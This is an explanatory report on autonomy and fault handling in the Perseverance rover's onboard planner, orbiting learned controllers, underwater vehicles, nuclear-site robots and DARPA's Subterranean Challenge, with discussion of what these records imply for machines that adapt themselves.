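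Suppose a drive is due to end at 13:30 but finishes at 12:50. The next activity uses an instrument that must be heated first. Operators expected heating to take 40 minutes and the activity to start at 14:10, but they allowed the planner to start it at any time between 13:00 and 15:00. The instrument is warmer than expected and needs only 25 minutes of heating, so the planner moves the start to 13:15. This frees 55 minutes, which the rover can use to sleep or do an optional task, such as filming dust devils.

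The planner places activities one at a time and never moves one it has already placed, which can produce a poor schedule. Suppose it first places a two-hour task at 10:00, although the task could run any time before 14:00. A measurement that has to run from 11:00 to 12:00 will then not fit, though both would fit if the task started at noon. Operators know the order in which the planner places activities, so they can look for such conflicts beforehand.

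The planner always finishes its calculation. Engineers proved this by showing that each part of the program does a limited amount of work. They replaced one calculation of heating times with a table to help ensure that the planner would finish. They also developed a way to adjust one of the planner's timing settings to its predicted running time, but the version on Mars uses a fixed value because they decided that the benefit didn't justify the extra complexity and testing.

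People still decide what each activity consists of, when it may run and what must happen before it. The plan may not take the battery below 40%, and a drive's own commands can stop it if the charge gets too low. Separate software manages radio contacts and responds to faults. On Earth, operators use a scheduler with the same core algorithm to predict what the planner will do and reconstruct what it did. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes a tool called Crosscheck that shows operators why an activity didn't fit in the schedule.

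### How the team extended the planner's authority

Work on the planner began in 2016, and its main test campaign began in October 2021, about eight months after Perseverance landed. Because the planner revises its schedule so often, the team could not test every possible day. They mostly tested one capability at a time, and also converted plans that had already run on Mars into plans for the new software. According to Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, they then extended its authority in stages:

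| Stage | What the planner could do |
|---|---|
| First trial on Mars, 2023 | Run dummy activities for about 30 minutes |
| Second trial | Manage radio contacts, sleep and heating, still with dummy activities |
| Third trial | Run a full sol (Martian day) of real work |
| Routine use, first phase | Start activities early or late and change their length, but keep their order |
| Routine use, second phase | Change the order, extend drives and add optional activities |

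According to Hazelrig (2025), the last of the capabilities the team wanted came in May 2024, seven months after routine use began. More than 150 staff took a training course beforehand. For the first six months or so, a specialist in the planner's behaviour joined each planning shift. The team never turned on some of the planner's features, including one for managing data volume, because the benefits didn't justify the work of testing and operating them.

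### What the planner achieved

By 25 September 2025, Perseverance's onboard planner had run 384 plans from Earth over 656 sols, with each plan covering 1.7 sols on average. It had run its scheduler 10,688 times, or about 28 times per plan. By December 2025, it had controlled the rover for more than 700 sols and driven it more than 20 km (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*). The planner was in control when the rover collected a rock sample containing possible signs of ancient microbial life, although scientists had chosen the rock.

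Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10%. Perseverance cannot repeat a Martian day without its onboard planner, so any such figure depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done otherwise. Comparison with its earlier performance is also difficult because its terrain and scientific goals have changed since 2023 and its generator has weakened.

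In an earlier, informal and narrower analysis, the team found that over more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the work in the main plan. These figures leave out one of the planner's other benefits: the rover ends more sols with energy to spare and needs fewer sols just to recharge. Since almost every optional activity fit, operators were probably too cautious and could have offered more. Waldram confirms that the operators' power model tended to overestimate consumption, so some of the energy the planner saved was wasted.

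### What went wrong with the planner

Between October 2023 and March 2025, the team filed 159 incident reports for the whole mission, of which 25 involved the planner or the new way of working. Most of the problems were found on the ground. Six of the 25 involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes three of these to errors in heating information, one to the planner's own software, one to both, and one to a ground procedure. Engineers prepared the heating information with new, partly automated tools, and people had to check the output by hand.

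The planner could also waste energy while correctly following a limit. It had to keep the battery's charge below 99.999%, so when the battery was nearly full, it left the rover's computer on. This drained the battery more than the rover's usual method of shedding surplus power would have.

Some equipment was poorly suited to flexible scheduling. When a heater on the sample-handling arm turns on or off, it puts extra load on the arm, so operators had to keep the rover awake through several activities. Chien reports that flexible heating can improve measurements from SHERLOC, an instrument that searches for organic compounds, because it no longer has to run too warm. Waldram lists SHERLOC as poorly suited to flexible heating because its safe temperature range is narrow. Both can be true if operators allow flexible heating only for some measurements.

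Removing the old margins also made some plans fragile. If a drive has to start by a certain time, an earlier activity that runs long can delay it past that time. Operators therefore set a time when the earlier activity must stop.

None of these incidents forced the team to return to fixed schedules, although it did so for solar conjunction and a software update. Conjunction is the longest planned period without commands from Earth, so the planner's record comes almost entirely from plans lasting one to three sols. That record provides little evidence of how the planner would manage a gap of several weeks.

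### Learned controllers in orbit

Machine-learned controllers have a much shorter record. Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning in space, three of which report tests in orbit. The reviewers count papers about the same series of tests as one demonstration, so the three papers cover only two.

The University of Würzburg tested a learned controller on InnoCube, a satellite about the size of three 10-centimetre cubes. Researchers trained a neural network in simulation to turn the satellite with its reaction wheels, then uploaded it. During a nine-minute radio pass on 30 October 2025, the network turned the satellite to an orientation the team had chosen. It later repeated such manoeuvres, and the team compared its performance with the conventional controller's.

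The main technical risk was that the real satellite would behave differently from the simulated one, but the network worked despite the difference. However, its parameters did not change in orbit, and the first test took place while the satellite was in contact with the ground. The 2026 CubeSat flight by Hobbs and colleagues also used a network with fixed parameters. SpIRIT retrained part of a model in orbit, but that model only sorted pictures. So far, missions have mostly demonstrated learned control and learning in orbit separately.

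### How much applies to machines that change themselves

NASA's teams all kept conventional protection running beneath the autonomous software. This practice should work well for adaptive systems too, because a battery cutoff works the same way whether a fixed planner or a learning model is draining the battery. Teams still need to test the protection under conditions that a changed model might create. For example, a scheduler could learn to get more work done by running the battery down to the cutoff every day, which might wear the battery out.

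Many of the faults lay in timing and data rather than in the decision-making software's choices. Remote Agent had a good plan but stalled on a timing fault while carrying it out, and errors in heating data caused more failed activities on Perseverance than the planner's code did. A learning system would have the same kinds of faults, but bad data could also affect its training. A wrong heating table delays one measurement on Perseverance, but a model trained on that delay might learn to avoid the measurement altogether.

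Some test results would still hold after an update. A neural network of fixed size performs the same number of calculations and uses the same amount of memory whatever its parameters are, so engineers don't have to measure its running time or memory use again after each update. Its choices can change completely, however, so earlier tests of them no longer apply.

Extending authority in stages is harder to transfer to adaptive systems. Perseverance's team could rely on what they had learned in the first phase because the planner used the same basic method in the second. Across its first 656 sols, no fault in the planner forced them to abandon it. If the sols were independent, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that such a fault occurs on fewer than one sol in about 220. If the planner had retrained itself every night, the same record would cover 656 versions for one sol each and would be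 weak evidence about the latest one.

Operators could treat that record as a test of the learning procedure, with each night's update as one trial. This would be reasonable if every update started from the same approved model. If each update built on the last, the model would move further from the approved version, and hundreds of safe early updates would be weak evidence about later ones. Resetting the machine to the approved model at each contact would make the trials more comparable, but it would lose what it had learned unless people approved the new version first.

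## What underwater vehicles have shown

Perseverance's operators usually send it a new plan every day or two, but an underwater vehicle that works without a ship loses contact every time it dives. Its operators may not learn of a fault until it next surfaces, if it does. None of the vehicles below had a controller that learned during its missions. Some of their fault detectors used machine learning, but engineers had trained them beforehand and ran them on recorded data, on shore or in a tank.

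### Surfacing to ask for help

The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California operates small propeller-driven vehicles, known as the Tethys class, that can stay at sea for 21 days. Kemp and Raanan, in *Actuator Fault-Detection for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Using Unsupervised Learning*, describe how these vehicles handle faults:

1. Software in each subsystem compares readings with thresholds that engineers have set.
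2. If a reading crosses its threshold a set number of times in a row, the software tries to recover.
3. If that fails, the vehicle surfaces and contacts an operator by satellite.
4. The operator either clears the fault or ends the mission.

An unpublished 2014 report cited by Kemp and Raanan covered 10,000 hours of missions and suggested that 95% of the faults were false alarms, which operators easily cleared. Of the false alarms, 60% came from the actuators (the motors and other moving parts), 35% from the control software and 5% from the sensors.

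Earlier studies of two Autosub vehicles found a failure every 10 to 20 hours on average, without separating real faults from false alarms. If a Tethys vehicle reported a fault every 10 hours, it would send about 50 reports in 21 days, and only two or three would be real. It would have to stop work and surface for each one. So a vehicle with enough battery for three weeks would still need a person more than twice a day, mostly to confirm that nothing was wrong.

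This arrangement works in open water with a satellite overhead. During a long contact gap, the vehicle would have to either abandon its mission over a probable false alarm or carry on with a possible fault. The high rate of false alarms is also bad for operators, since someone who cleared every report without looking would be right 95% of the time.

Requiring several threshold crossings in a row should filter out brief errors. Kemp and Raanan tested this on the mass shifter, a motor that slides the battery backwards and forwards to tilt the vehicle. They measured the motor's current and speed, and built a detector that flags unusual combinations of the two:

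D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a pair of readings, μ is the normal average and Σ describes how the two readings normally vary together. The detector raised an alarm when D exceeded about 3. It flagged 91% of faulty readings and 2.2% of normal ones. It also flagged 92% of readings from two kinds of fault that the researchers had not used when setting it up. However, they left out data in which a loosened screw had no visible effect, so the detector would miss more cases of that fault in practice. They tested it on data from a specially instrumented mass shifter, not during a mission.

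Requiring eight alarms in a row made false alarms only 20 times rarer. If the false alarms had been independent, it would have made them about 100 billion times rarer. The speed reading was often wrong for up to 1.5 seconds after the motor started, which produced between 5 and 15 false alarms in a row. Requiring 16 would have removed these. But the motor sometimes runs for only one second, long enough for 10 readings, so the detector could never have caught a fault during such a short movement.

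### MBARI's topic model

The thresholds could also miss a serious fault. In September 2013, a Tethys vehicle was diving in Monterey Bay when a screw in its mass shifter broke. The battery slid forward, making the vehicle so nose-heavy that it hit the seabed. Its software took about 50 minutes to detect a "failure to ascend", and the emergency response failed to bring it up. The vehicle stayed on the bottom for 27 hours, and its operators found it on a beach eight kilometres from its last reported position.

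Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues, in *Detection of Unanticipated Faults for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Using Online Topic Models*, used recordings of this accident to train a different kind of detector. Topic models come from text analysis, where they find groups of words that tend to appear together. The researchers turned sensor readings into "words" by dividing each of 14 measurements, such as pitch and thruster power, into 25 ranges. With six yes-or-no signals, this gave a vocabulary of 356 words. The model explains the words at time t as a mixture of topics:

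P(w | t) = Σₖ P(w | k) P(k | t)

P(w | k) is how often word w appears in topic k, and P(k | t) is that topic's share at time t. The algorithm adds a topic when the existing ones explain the data poorly, so nobody has to set the number of topics in advance. It found eight topics in the 2013 data. Six matched the vehicle's normal behaviour, such as descending or floating at the surface, and two matched its behaviour when crippled.

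People then labelled the topics. To classify new data, software compares the current mix of words with each topic and chooses the closest. It measures the difference between two mixes p and q as the average of Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ) and Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ).

| Deployment | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, broken screw | Training | Detected the fault 51 minutes before the onboard system and 25 seconds before the vehicle hit the seabed |
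| 2015, disabled mass shifter | Test | Detected the fault 1.65 minutes after the onboard system and 3.8 minutes before impact, with no false alarms |
| 2016, no fault | Test | No false alarms |

The 51-minute lead is the least reliable of these results, because the model had trained on that accident and people had labelled its topics afterwards. On new data, MBARI's existing thresholds were faster. The 2015 fault also affected the same device as the fault in the training data, so the test provides little evidence about faults that nobody anticipated. The absence of false alarms is encouraging given MBARI's record, but the two test deployments covered only a few days.

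Raanan and colleagues think the vehicle could have prevented the 2013 impact by shutting off its thruster and adding buoyancy if it had detected the fault. A warning of 25 seconds would have left little margin for error.

The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it explains the current data, gives better evidence that new faults can be detected. Apart from an initial period when the model had learned very little, perplexity was highest when the 2013 fault began. But it also rose whenever the vehicle switched between diving and climbing, so an alarm based on it could go off when nothing was wrong. After the fault began, perplexity fell as the model learned what data from a vehicle stuck on the seabed looks like, so the alarm could stop detecting a fault that persists, as could other monitors whose reference adapts. The algorithm can learn as data arrives, but the researchers ran it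 on recordings and kept its topics fixed during the tests.

### A glider with one wing

MBARI had to wait for accidents to get examples of serious faults, but a British project called ALADDIN created some deliberately. Researchers from University College London and the National Oceanography Centre worked on faults in underwater gliders, which change their buoyancy to rise and sink and use wings to turn that movement into forward motion. The University of York's *Assuring Long-term Autonomy through Detection and Diagnosis of Irregularities in Normal operation* explains that experts have to pilot and monitor these vehicles, which keeps costs high and limits how many can operate at once.

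The project's detector needed only data from normal operation. It used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another learns to distinguish it from real data. A third network learns to summarise real data so that the first can recreate it. Detectors of this type generally give a high anomaly score to data that the networks recreate badly or that looks artificial.

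The trial took place off Mallorca during a project that ran from 2 to 19 July 2021, according to JERICO-S3's *Fault detection, isolation and Recovery fOr uNderwaTer glIdERS* (2023), a report from a European programme that gives researchers access to marine facilities. Local staff repeatedly recovered the glider, altered it and put it back in the water. They removed the right wing, then replaced it and removed the left. They also moved small weights from one side to the other and put the battery in the wrong position. The London team followed the trial remotely because of pandemic travel rules.

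Removing either wing produced a high anomaly score. The wrong weights and battery position also produced relatively high scores, although each weight was only 15.5 grams. But scores were also high at the start, when the glider had no faults. The team had set it to dive at 30 degrees and then 18 degrees, and the training data included neither angle. An adaptive vehicle that switched to a better diving angle could set off the same alarm, so its monitor would need a record of the controller's changes.

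The glider also had three unplanned faults: a slow valve leak, a small sensor offset and high energy use. The team could not test whether their software would diagnose these correctly, because earlier deployments had provided no examples of them. JERICO-S3 reports that the software correctly "detected and identified" the simulated faults, but later describes the diagnosis system as still in development. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software detected large changes, but weaker evidence that it could determine their cause.

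This detector ran on shore, using the reduced data that the glider sent after each dive, so it could help a pilot decide what to do next but could not help the glider during a dive. The University of York reports that the centre later added the project's tools to its control system for remote vehicles. The project also found that diagnosis models worked well only on vehicles very similar to those in their training data, and developed another model to address this.

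### Two thousand kilometres without a ship

In May 2022, the National Oceanography Centre launched a new version of Autosub Long Range, a 750-kilogram underwater vehicle, from Plymouth. *Autosub Long Range 1500* (Phillips, Templeton et al., 2023) describes its five-week trip to the edge of the continental shelf and back. The vehicle covered about 2,000 km without a ship alongside and used half its energy. It ran conventional control software and surfaced roughly once a day to send data and receive instructions.

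Before the voyage, the team ran the vehicle continuously for ten days in Loch Ness, tested the software with real hardware for six weeks and simulated the 43 most complex missions. The voyage still revealed two faults that none of this testing had exposed.

The first involved the compass. To calibrate it, the vehicle drives around a square with 250-metre sides. The magnetic readings should plot as a circle, and the offset of its centre from zero is the error to subtract. The direction of the Earth's magnetic field changes by about one degree along the route, which could put the vehicle 1.6 km off course after 90 km. The operators therefore decided to recalibrate west of the Isles of Scilly.

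The first calibration attempt failed because the operators didn't allow enough time for it. The second appeared to work, so they sent the vehicle to a point about 90 km south. When it surfaced more than two days later, it was still close to where it had started. A software bug had applied bad values after the failed calibration.

The operators ran a short test, then restarted the vehicle remotely to restore the values from Plymouth. After another short test, they divided the long trip into shorter ones to keep checking the vehicle's navigation. The failure closely resembles a bad onboard update, although the compass settings were not a learned model. The vehicle measured its surroundings, changed its own settings and carried on with no sign that the new settings were worse. It probably seemed to be on course by its own estimate, which depended on the faulty compass. A short run between two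 GPS fixes could have exposed the error before the long trip.

The second fault appeared on 22 May, near the edge of the shelf. The vehicle's downward-facing sonar began to report that the seabed was much closer than it was, and on repeated dives the software brought the vehicle to the surface to avoid a collision. The software waits ten seconds before acting on such readings, but the false ones lasted longer than that. MBARI's software had required several readings in a row, and its false readings had also lasted long enough to meet the requirement. Phillips and colleagues found that the sonar was prone to false readings when it could not detect the bottom, especially in water full of plankton. The voyage took place during the spring bloom, unlike earlier trials.

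The operators could not determine the cause from the reduced data that the vehicle sent by satellite. They didn't want to leave it at the surface, where waves could damage its steering. They drove it about ten kilometres towards shallower water, where test dives worked, and then changed its route to follow the seabed down the slope. It reached a depth of more than 1,000 metres this way.

After the trip, the engineers filtered many of the false readings out of the recorded data. They also decided to add a setting that lets operators ignore echoes from close to the vehicle. People corrected both faults within a few days because the vehicle kept returning to the surface.

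### Lost under the ice

Under an ice shelf, the same reaction to false sonar readings would have pressed the vehicle against the ice and could have trapped it.

Autosub2, an earlier vehicle in the same British programme, had trouble under ice twice. In 2004 an ice keel, a ridge that projects downwards from floating ice, blocked its way off Greenland. Software that checked only for faults in the vehicle's motors and sensors would not have detected this obstacle. Autosub2 survived, but in February 2005 the centre lost it beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica.

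A formal inquiry could not establish the cause of the loss, but considered a power failure and an unplanned emergency abort to be leading possibilities. Either could have left the vehicle stuck under the ice, but a power failure calls for more reliable electrical parts, while an unplanned abort calls for an emergency response that does not make the vehicle float upwards. Before sending a successor, Autosub3, on its first ice-shelf missions, the centre asked experts to estimate the risk of losing it.

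The University of Gothenburg lost its vehicle Ran beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica in January 2024. Ran had travelled about 1,000 km under the shelf in 2022. It completed one more dive there in 2024 but did not arrive at its meeting point after a later dive. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing.

The university suspected, but could not confirm, that Ran had encountered a problem and that something had then prevented it from getting out. A collision, a navigation error, a jammed rudder and a dead battery would all have looked the same to the people waiting for it. The team hoped to replace the vehicle but knew of no fault to correct in the next one.

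Ran's earlier success was weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. If the risk is the same for every kilometre, 1,000 km without a loss is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 26% of losing the vehicle on a 100 km dive. In *Over the horizon and under ice*, a National Oceanography Centre presentation, Tiahlo lists lessons from such campaigns, including the need for staff who understand the technology well, detailed knowledge of the environment, and luck.

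The loss of an adaptive vehicle would be even harder to explain than Ran's, because the final version of its model would disappear with it. This is another reason to pause learning at the last contact before each dive under ice.

### A language model and a missing rudder

Operators can prepare only for faults that they can imagine. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, tested whether a large language model could plan a response to other faults. Their system works in four steps:

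1. Ten times a second, software measures how far the vehicle is from its planned route.
2. If the distance exceeds 3.0 metres five times in a row, the software sends the language model a description of the vehicle, its mission and its physical limits. A large heading error or a signal from the rudder sensor can also trigger this step.
3. The model proposes a new route, turning radius and speed.
4. A conventional program checks that the vehicle would stay inside the permitted area, keep to its speed limits and be able to make the turns. If the plan fails, the model tries again. After too many failures, the vehicle slows down and holds its heading.

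The team tested the system in a calm lake with a vehicle 1.83 metres long. In the fault test, they removed the vehicle's lower rudder before launch and programmed a turn with a radius of four metres. They had estimated that the vehicle could not turn more tightly than about ten metres without that rudder, so it was bound to leave the route. The language model proposed a radius of 12 metres and cut the speed from two knots to one. The plan passed all three checks at the first attempt, and the vehicle completed its mission.

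In the test with a healthy vehicle, the greatest distance from the route was 2.8 metres, only 0.2 metres below the alarm threshold. That margin is much smaller than the GPS receiver's listed accuracy of ±10 metres. GPS errors usually change slowly, so measurements within a short run may agree with each other much more closely than that. But this also makes the five-in-a-row rule less useful, because five readings within half a second will share nearly the same error.

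Chen and colleagues report no false alarms in the healthy run, which went 80 metres out and back at about one metre a second. That takes less than three minutes, not counting the turns. With no false alarms in three minutes, the true rate could still be as high as one a minute, at 95% confidence. The healthy vehicle also turned more widely, with a seven-metre radius, so the tests do not show how it would have handled the four-metre turn.

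A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let a damaged vehicle stray further before it responded. Designers would need many healthy runs in different conditions to choose a suitable value. The problem is worse underwater, where GPS does not work. Autosub Long Range typically surfaced with a position error of up to 2% of the distance it had travelled. Even a 1% error would put a vehicle's estimated position three metres out after only 300 metres.

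The fault test is also weak evidence that a language model was necessary. The model's instructions included the vehicle's physical limits, so a simple rule that chose a radius slightly above the minimum and halved the speed might have worked just as well. The lake tests did not compare the two. In simulations, the model did suggest less obvious corrections, such as holding the rudder at about 11.5 degrees to counter a steady current. This correction was outside the plan format that the three checks covered, so the system needed a separate check that the angle was within safe limits.

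The vehicle stayed in contact throughout. It remained within 30 centimetres of the surface, and the language model ran on a computer on shore, connected by a mobile phone network. Chen and colleagues plan to move the model on board. Their design stores past faults and successful recoveries and adds relevant ones to the model's later instructions, so the system's behaviour could change between missions even if the model's parameters did not. A change envelope would therefore have to limit what goes into this memory as well as changes to the parameters.

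Detecting a fault from the vehicle's response to its thrusters would avoid the need to know its exact distance from a route. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes*, estimate the unexplained force on a vehicle and subtract the amount that a learned model predicts for a healthy one:

r = d̂ − μ

Here d̂ is the estimated unexplained force, μ is the prediction and r is the difference between them. If a thruster should deliver 20 newtons but delivers only 60% of that, r should be about 8 newtons in the direction opposite to the thrust. The learned model also estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. A difference of 8 newtons is strong evidence of a fault if the prediction is normally accurate to within one newton, but not if it is often wrong by ten.

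The method diagnosed thruster faults reliably in a laboratory tank. It assumes that only one thruster fails at a time and that outside forces such as currents are negligible. At sea, a current that pushed the vehicle sideways could look like a weak thruster.

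## What robots in nuclear sites have shown

A robot inside a damaged reactor building may have a live link for most of its mission and then lose it for good, even with its operators close by, whereas an underwater vehicle loses contact on every dive and usually regains it. People operate most of these robots remotely, either by steering them or by starting preprogrammed movements. Few learn, and none of those described below is known to have changed its own model while it worked. Their record is useful mainly for what it shows about retrieving machines and about sensors that fail slowly.

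### Why a nearby robot loses contact

Thick concrete absorbs radio signals, and steel doors, pipes and tanks reflect them. Before the Japanese robot Quince went into the Fukushima Daiichi plant in June 2011, tests showed that a wireless link would be unreliable inside the reactor buildings, so its developers added a cable. But cables snag on stairs and debris. A robot with a cable also has to leave the way it came, because returning on the other side of a pillar would wrap the cable around it.

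Radiation limits how long the electronics work. *Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026), by the plant's owner, TEPCO, gives dose rates of up to about 70 grays an hour on the route into Unit 2's reactor vessel. (A gray measures the radiation energy a material absorbs.) JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, wants cameras used in removing the melted fuel to withstand at least 100,000 grays, which they would absorb in about 60 days at that rate. A camera that can withstand only 200 grays would last less than three hours. If it has to return through the same radiation, it should turn round within 86 minutes, by which time it will have used half its tolerance.

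### Robots left inside Fukushima Daiichi

On 20 October 2011, the robot Quince measured radiation and took photographs in the Unit 2 reactor building, then got stuck on the third floor on its way out. Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* reports that communication failed afterwards. The cable snagged, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or snapped, according to *Japan’s Robots*. Both may be true, since a robot can break a snagged cable by pulling on it. Two improved versions followed in February 2012. The roboticist Asama (2024) lists remedies for such failures, including combining wired and wireless links, training operators better, and using mechanical parts that need no semiconductors.

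In April 2015, TEPCO sent a snake-like robot into Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. Operators lost control of it on 10 April, after it had examined 14 of 18 planned spots. According to IBTimes UK's *Hitachi GE robot snake in Fukushima Daiichi*, TEPCO decided to cut the robot's cable and postponed a second robot due to enter through a different opening. The second robot went in a few days later, and TEPCO abandoned it too after radiation degraded its camera.

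Two robots entered Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi in February 2017. The first was clearing a path when its camera picture began to darken after about two hours, and operators brought it out while they could still see. A week later, a survey robot jammed on the same route, probably because debris had got into one of its tracks. Its operators had no warning they could act on, and TEPCO left the robot inside.

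### Getting fuel debris out, and the machine back

According to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026), the three damaged reactors contain 880 tons of debris, most of it melted fuel mixed with metal and concrete. TEPCO has so far removed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total.

TEPCO took both samples from Unit 2 with a telescopic device that worked like a fishing rod. On 17 September 2024, pictures from both cameras at the end of the device stopped reaching the control room. TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) describes checks of the cables, connectors and video converters. JAEA attributes the failure to electric charge that radiation had built up on a camera's circuit board. The second camera was a poor backup because the same radiation reached both.

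TEPCO resumed its trial retrieval of fuel debris at Fukushima Daiichi on 28 October 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024). *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025), from Japan's industry ministry (METI), dates the two retrievals to 7 November 2024 and 22 April 2025. The second sample weighed 0.187 grams.

TEPCO has since replaced the device with a 22-metre robotic arm. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the arm entered Unit 2 on 2 October 2026. It will first cut away rails and cables with water jets and collect images and 3D data. TEPCO expects to remove several more grams of debris in 2027.

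The arm does not learn. It runs movement programs that engineers tested on full-size models of the opening, where it has only one or two centimetres to spare. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) describes how the company prepared to get it back:

- operators monitor the current in each joint's motor, and withdraw the arm if a reading suggests a coming fault;
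- when the arm has to stay inside, they leave it straight, so that it is easier to pull out;
- a second robot in the arm's sealed housing can replace its cameras, because they cannot withstand the whole planned dose;
- if the tip fails, operators can cut it off and recover the rest.

The company also showed in a test that it could bring the arm back without any working cameras, using only the control program and a virtual model of the surroundings. An adaptive machine needs the same kind of test, with its learned components switched off.

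Some faults got through the preparation. In July 2026, the brake on one joint would not release, although engineers had replaced the joint's motor during maintenance and tested the assembled arm. The brake locks when the power is off so that the arm cannot move if the supply fails. If it had stayed locked inside the reactor, it could have trapped the arm, but the team found the fault while the arm was still in its housing, behind a closed valve. During earlier checks, TEPCO (2026) had traced a communications error to water in a connector.

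A stranded robot can also block the next one. In 2015 there was another opening, but TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026) reports that Unit 3 has only one usable opening, about 14 centimetres wide. A robot that failed there could block access to the reactor until crews made a new way in. Designers should therefore mark doorways, pipes and narrow stairs as places where a robot may not wait, and have it leave them before it enters its safe state.

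Japan plans to give robots at the Fukushima nuclear plant more autonomy. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, summarises a Nikkei report that the government and TEPCO will form a group by the end of 2026 to study AI-controlled robots. Candidates include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. TEPCO aims to begin removing debris from Unit 3 in bulk in the 2037 financial year, so there is time to test such machines on less dangerous work.

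Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, also keeps people in charge of its robots. Its operators use remotely controlled submersibles in old fuel ponds. They use drones and the four-legged robot Spot to inspect buildings where people would receive too much radiation. Spot's software keeps the robot balanced and helps it avoid obstacles, while people decide where it goes and what it measures. This division of work is good while the communication link lasts, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do if the link fails.

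### How adaptation can hide a failing sensor

Radiation often damages electronics gradually. It traps electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which changes the voltage at which transistors switch and lets current leak through them. In a camera, this leakage makes pixels register light in complete darkness. Radiation can also turn the lens glass brown. For a learning machine this is a form of drift, because the same scene produces different data each day.

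Suppose a robot has a range sensor that overstates distances by an extra centimetre for every hour of exposure. Once an hour the robot parks in the same place, three metres from a wall, and measures the distance. If the reading has changed by less than three centimetres since the last check, the recalibration software accepts it as the new normal. The robot also carries a metal plate fixed one metre from the sensor, but the software does not use it.

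| Hours of exposure | Reading for the wall | Change since last check | Reading for the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 m | – | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 3.01 m | 1 cm | 1.01 m |
| 10 | 3.10 m | 1 cm | 1.10 m |
| 20 | 3.20 m | 1 cm | 1.20 m |

Like other monitors whose reference adapts, the wall check never raises an alarm. After 20 hours, a robot told to stop 30 centimetres from an obstacle stops 10 centimetres away, and after 30 hours it hits the obstacle. A check against the plate, with the same three-centimetre limit, would raise an alarm at the third hour.

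The plate works as an independent reference because radiation hardly changes its position and the learner cannot change its recorded distance. Checking the sensor against the plate can still miss some errors. For example, if the sensor's error grew in proportion to distance, a nine-centimetre error at three metres would be only three centimetres at the plate. A second reference further away, such as a marker at the entrance, would show that the error increases with distance.

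Even correct recalibration can hide a sensor's decline. Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, and its reading in complete darkness (the dark reading) starts at 5 and rises by 2.5 an hour. Software can subtract the dark reading and stretch the rest to normal contrast. After 80 hours the dark reading is 205, so only a fifth of the original range is left for the picture. The corrected picture still has normal brightness but fewer shades, and a model that keeps retraining on such pictures may continue to recognise most objects. After 100 hours every pixel is at its maximum, and the robot can no longer see anything through the camera.

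Operators who saw only the model's accuracy would have little warning that the camera was failing. If the telemetry included the dark reading, taken with the shutter closed, they could estimate after 20 hours that the camera had about 80 hours left at the same dose rate. The machine should therefore report its performance and how much it is correcting each sensor, and head back while the correction still works.

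### Robots that explored beyond radio range

The best evidence on robots that go out of contact indoors comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A single operator from each team had up to an hour to use a group of robots to find objects such as backpacks and phones. The February 2020 round took place in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State, which had the concrete walls and stairwells of a working plant but no radiation.

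Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021) describe in *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* how their team changed its approach to communication. In an earlier round, in a mine, their robots dropped small radio relays to extend the network, then drove over some of them. The operator spent much of the run dealing with communication faults. For the power plant, the team let each robot explore alone and then drive back towards the base until it had exchanged its data. One robot covered 1,337 metres in an hour this way and observed seven objects.

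With this method, the operator could not use a discovery until the robot got back into range. Robots gathered near the entrance, where they regained contact, and often did not return to the area they had been exploring. The team found 15 objects over four runs and calculated that it had lost another four to communication problems.

Relays can still be useful. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Frew and Heckman, 2021) describes robots that drop beacons and also explore beyond the network. But each relay adds something that can break. In *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), one robot snapped off all its relays in a tight turn because engineers had left the relays out of the robot's model of its own shape. In another run, a brief power cut disconnected the operator from most of the robots, which ran on batteries and were unaffected.

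The winners of the final in September 2021 limited how long each robot could be away. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the operator gave a robot between 5 and 13 minutes to explore and the same amount of time to return. The team thinks frequent returns worked better than one long trip because the operator could redirect the robots. In practice runs, the team scored seven points when it let a robot leave radio range and six when it did not, but the organisers had changed the course between those runs, so the difference means little.

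Robots that return with too many reports can overwhelm the operator. The team had set a gas detector to half the official threshold, and during the final one robot sent 30 reports in about five minutes. The operator, who also had to direct the other robots, scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. An adaptive robot should group similar reports before it regains contact.

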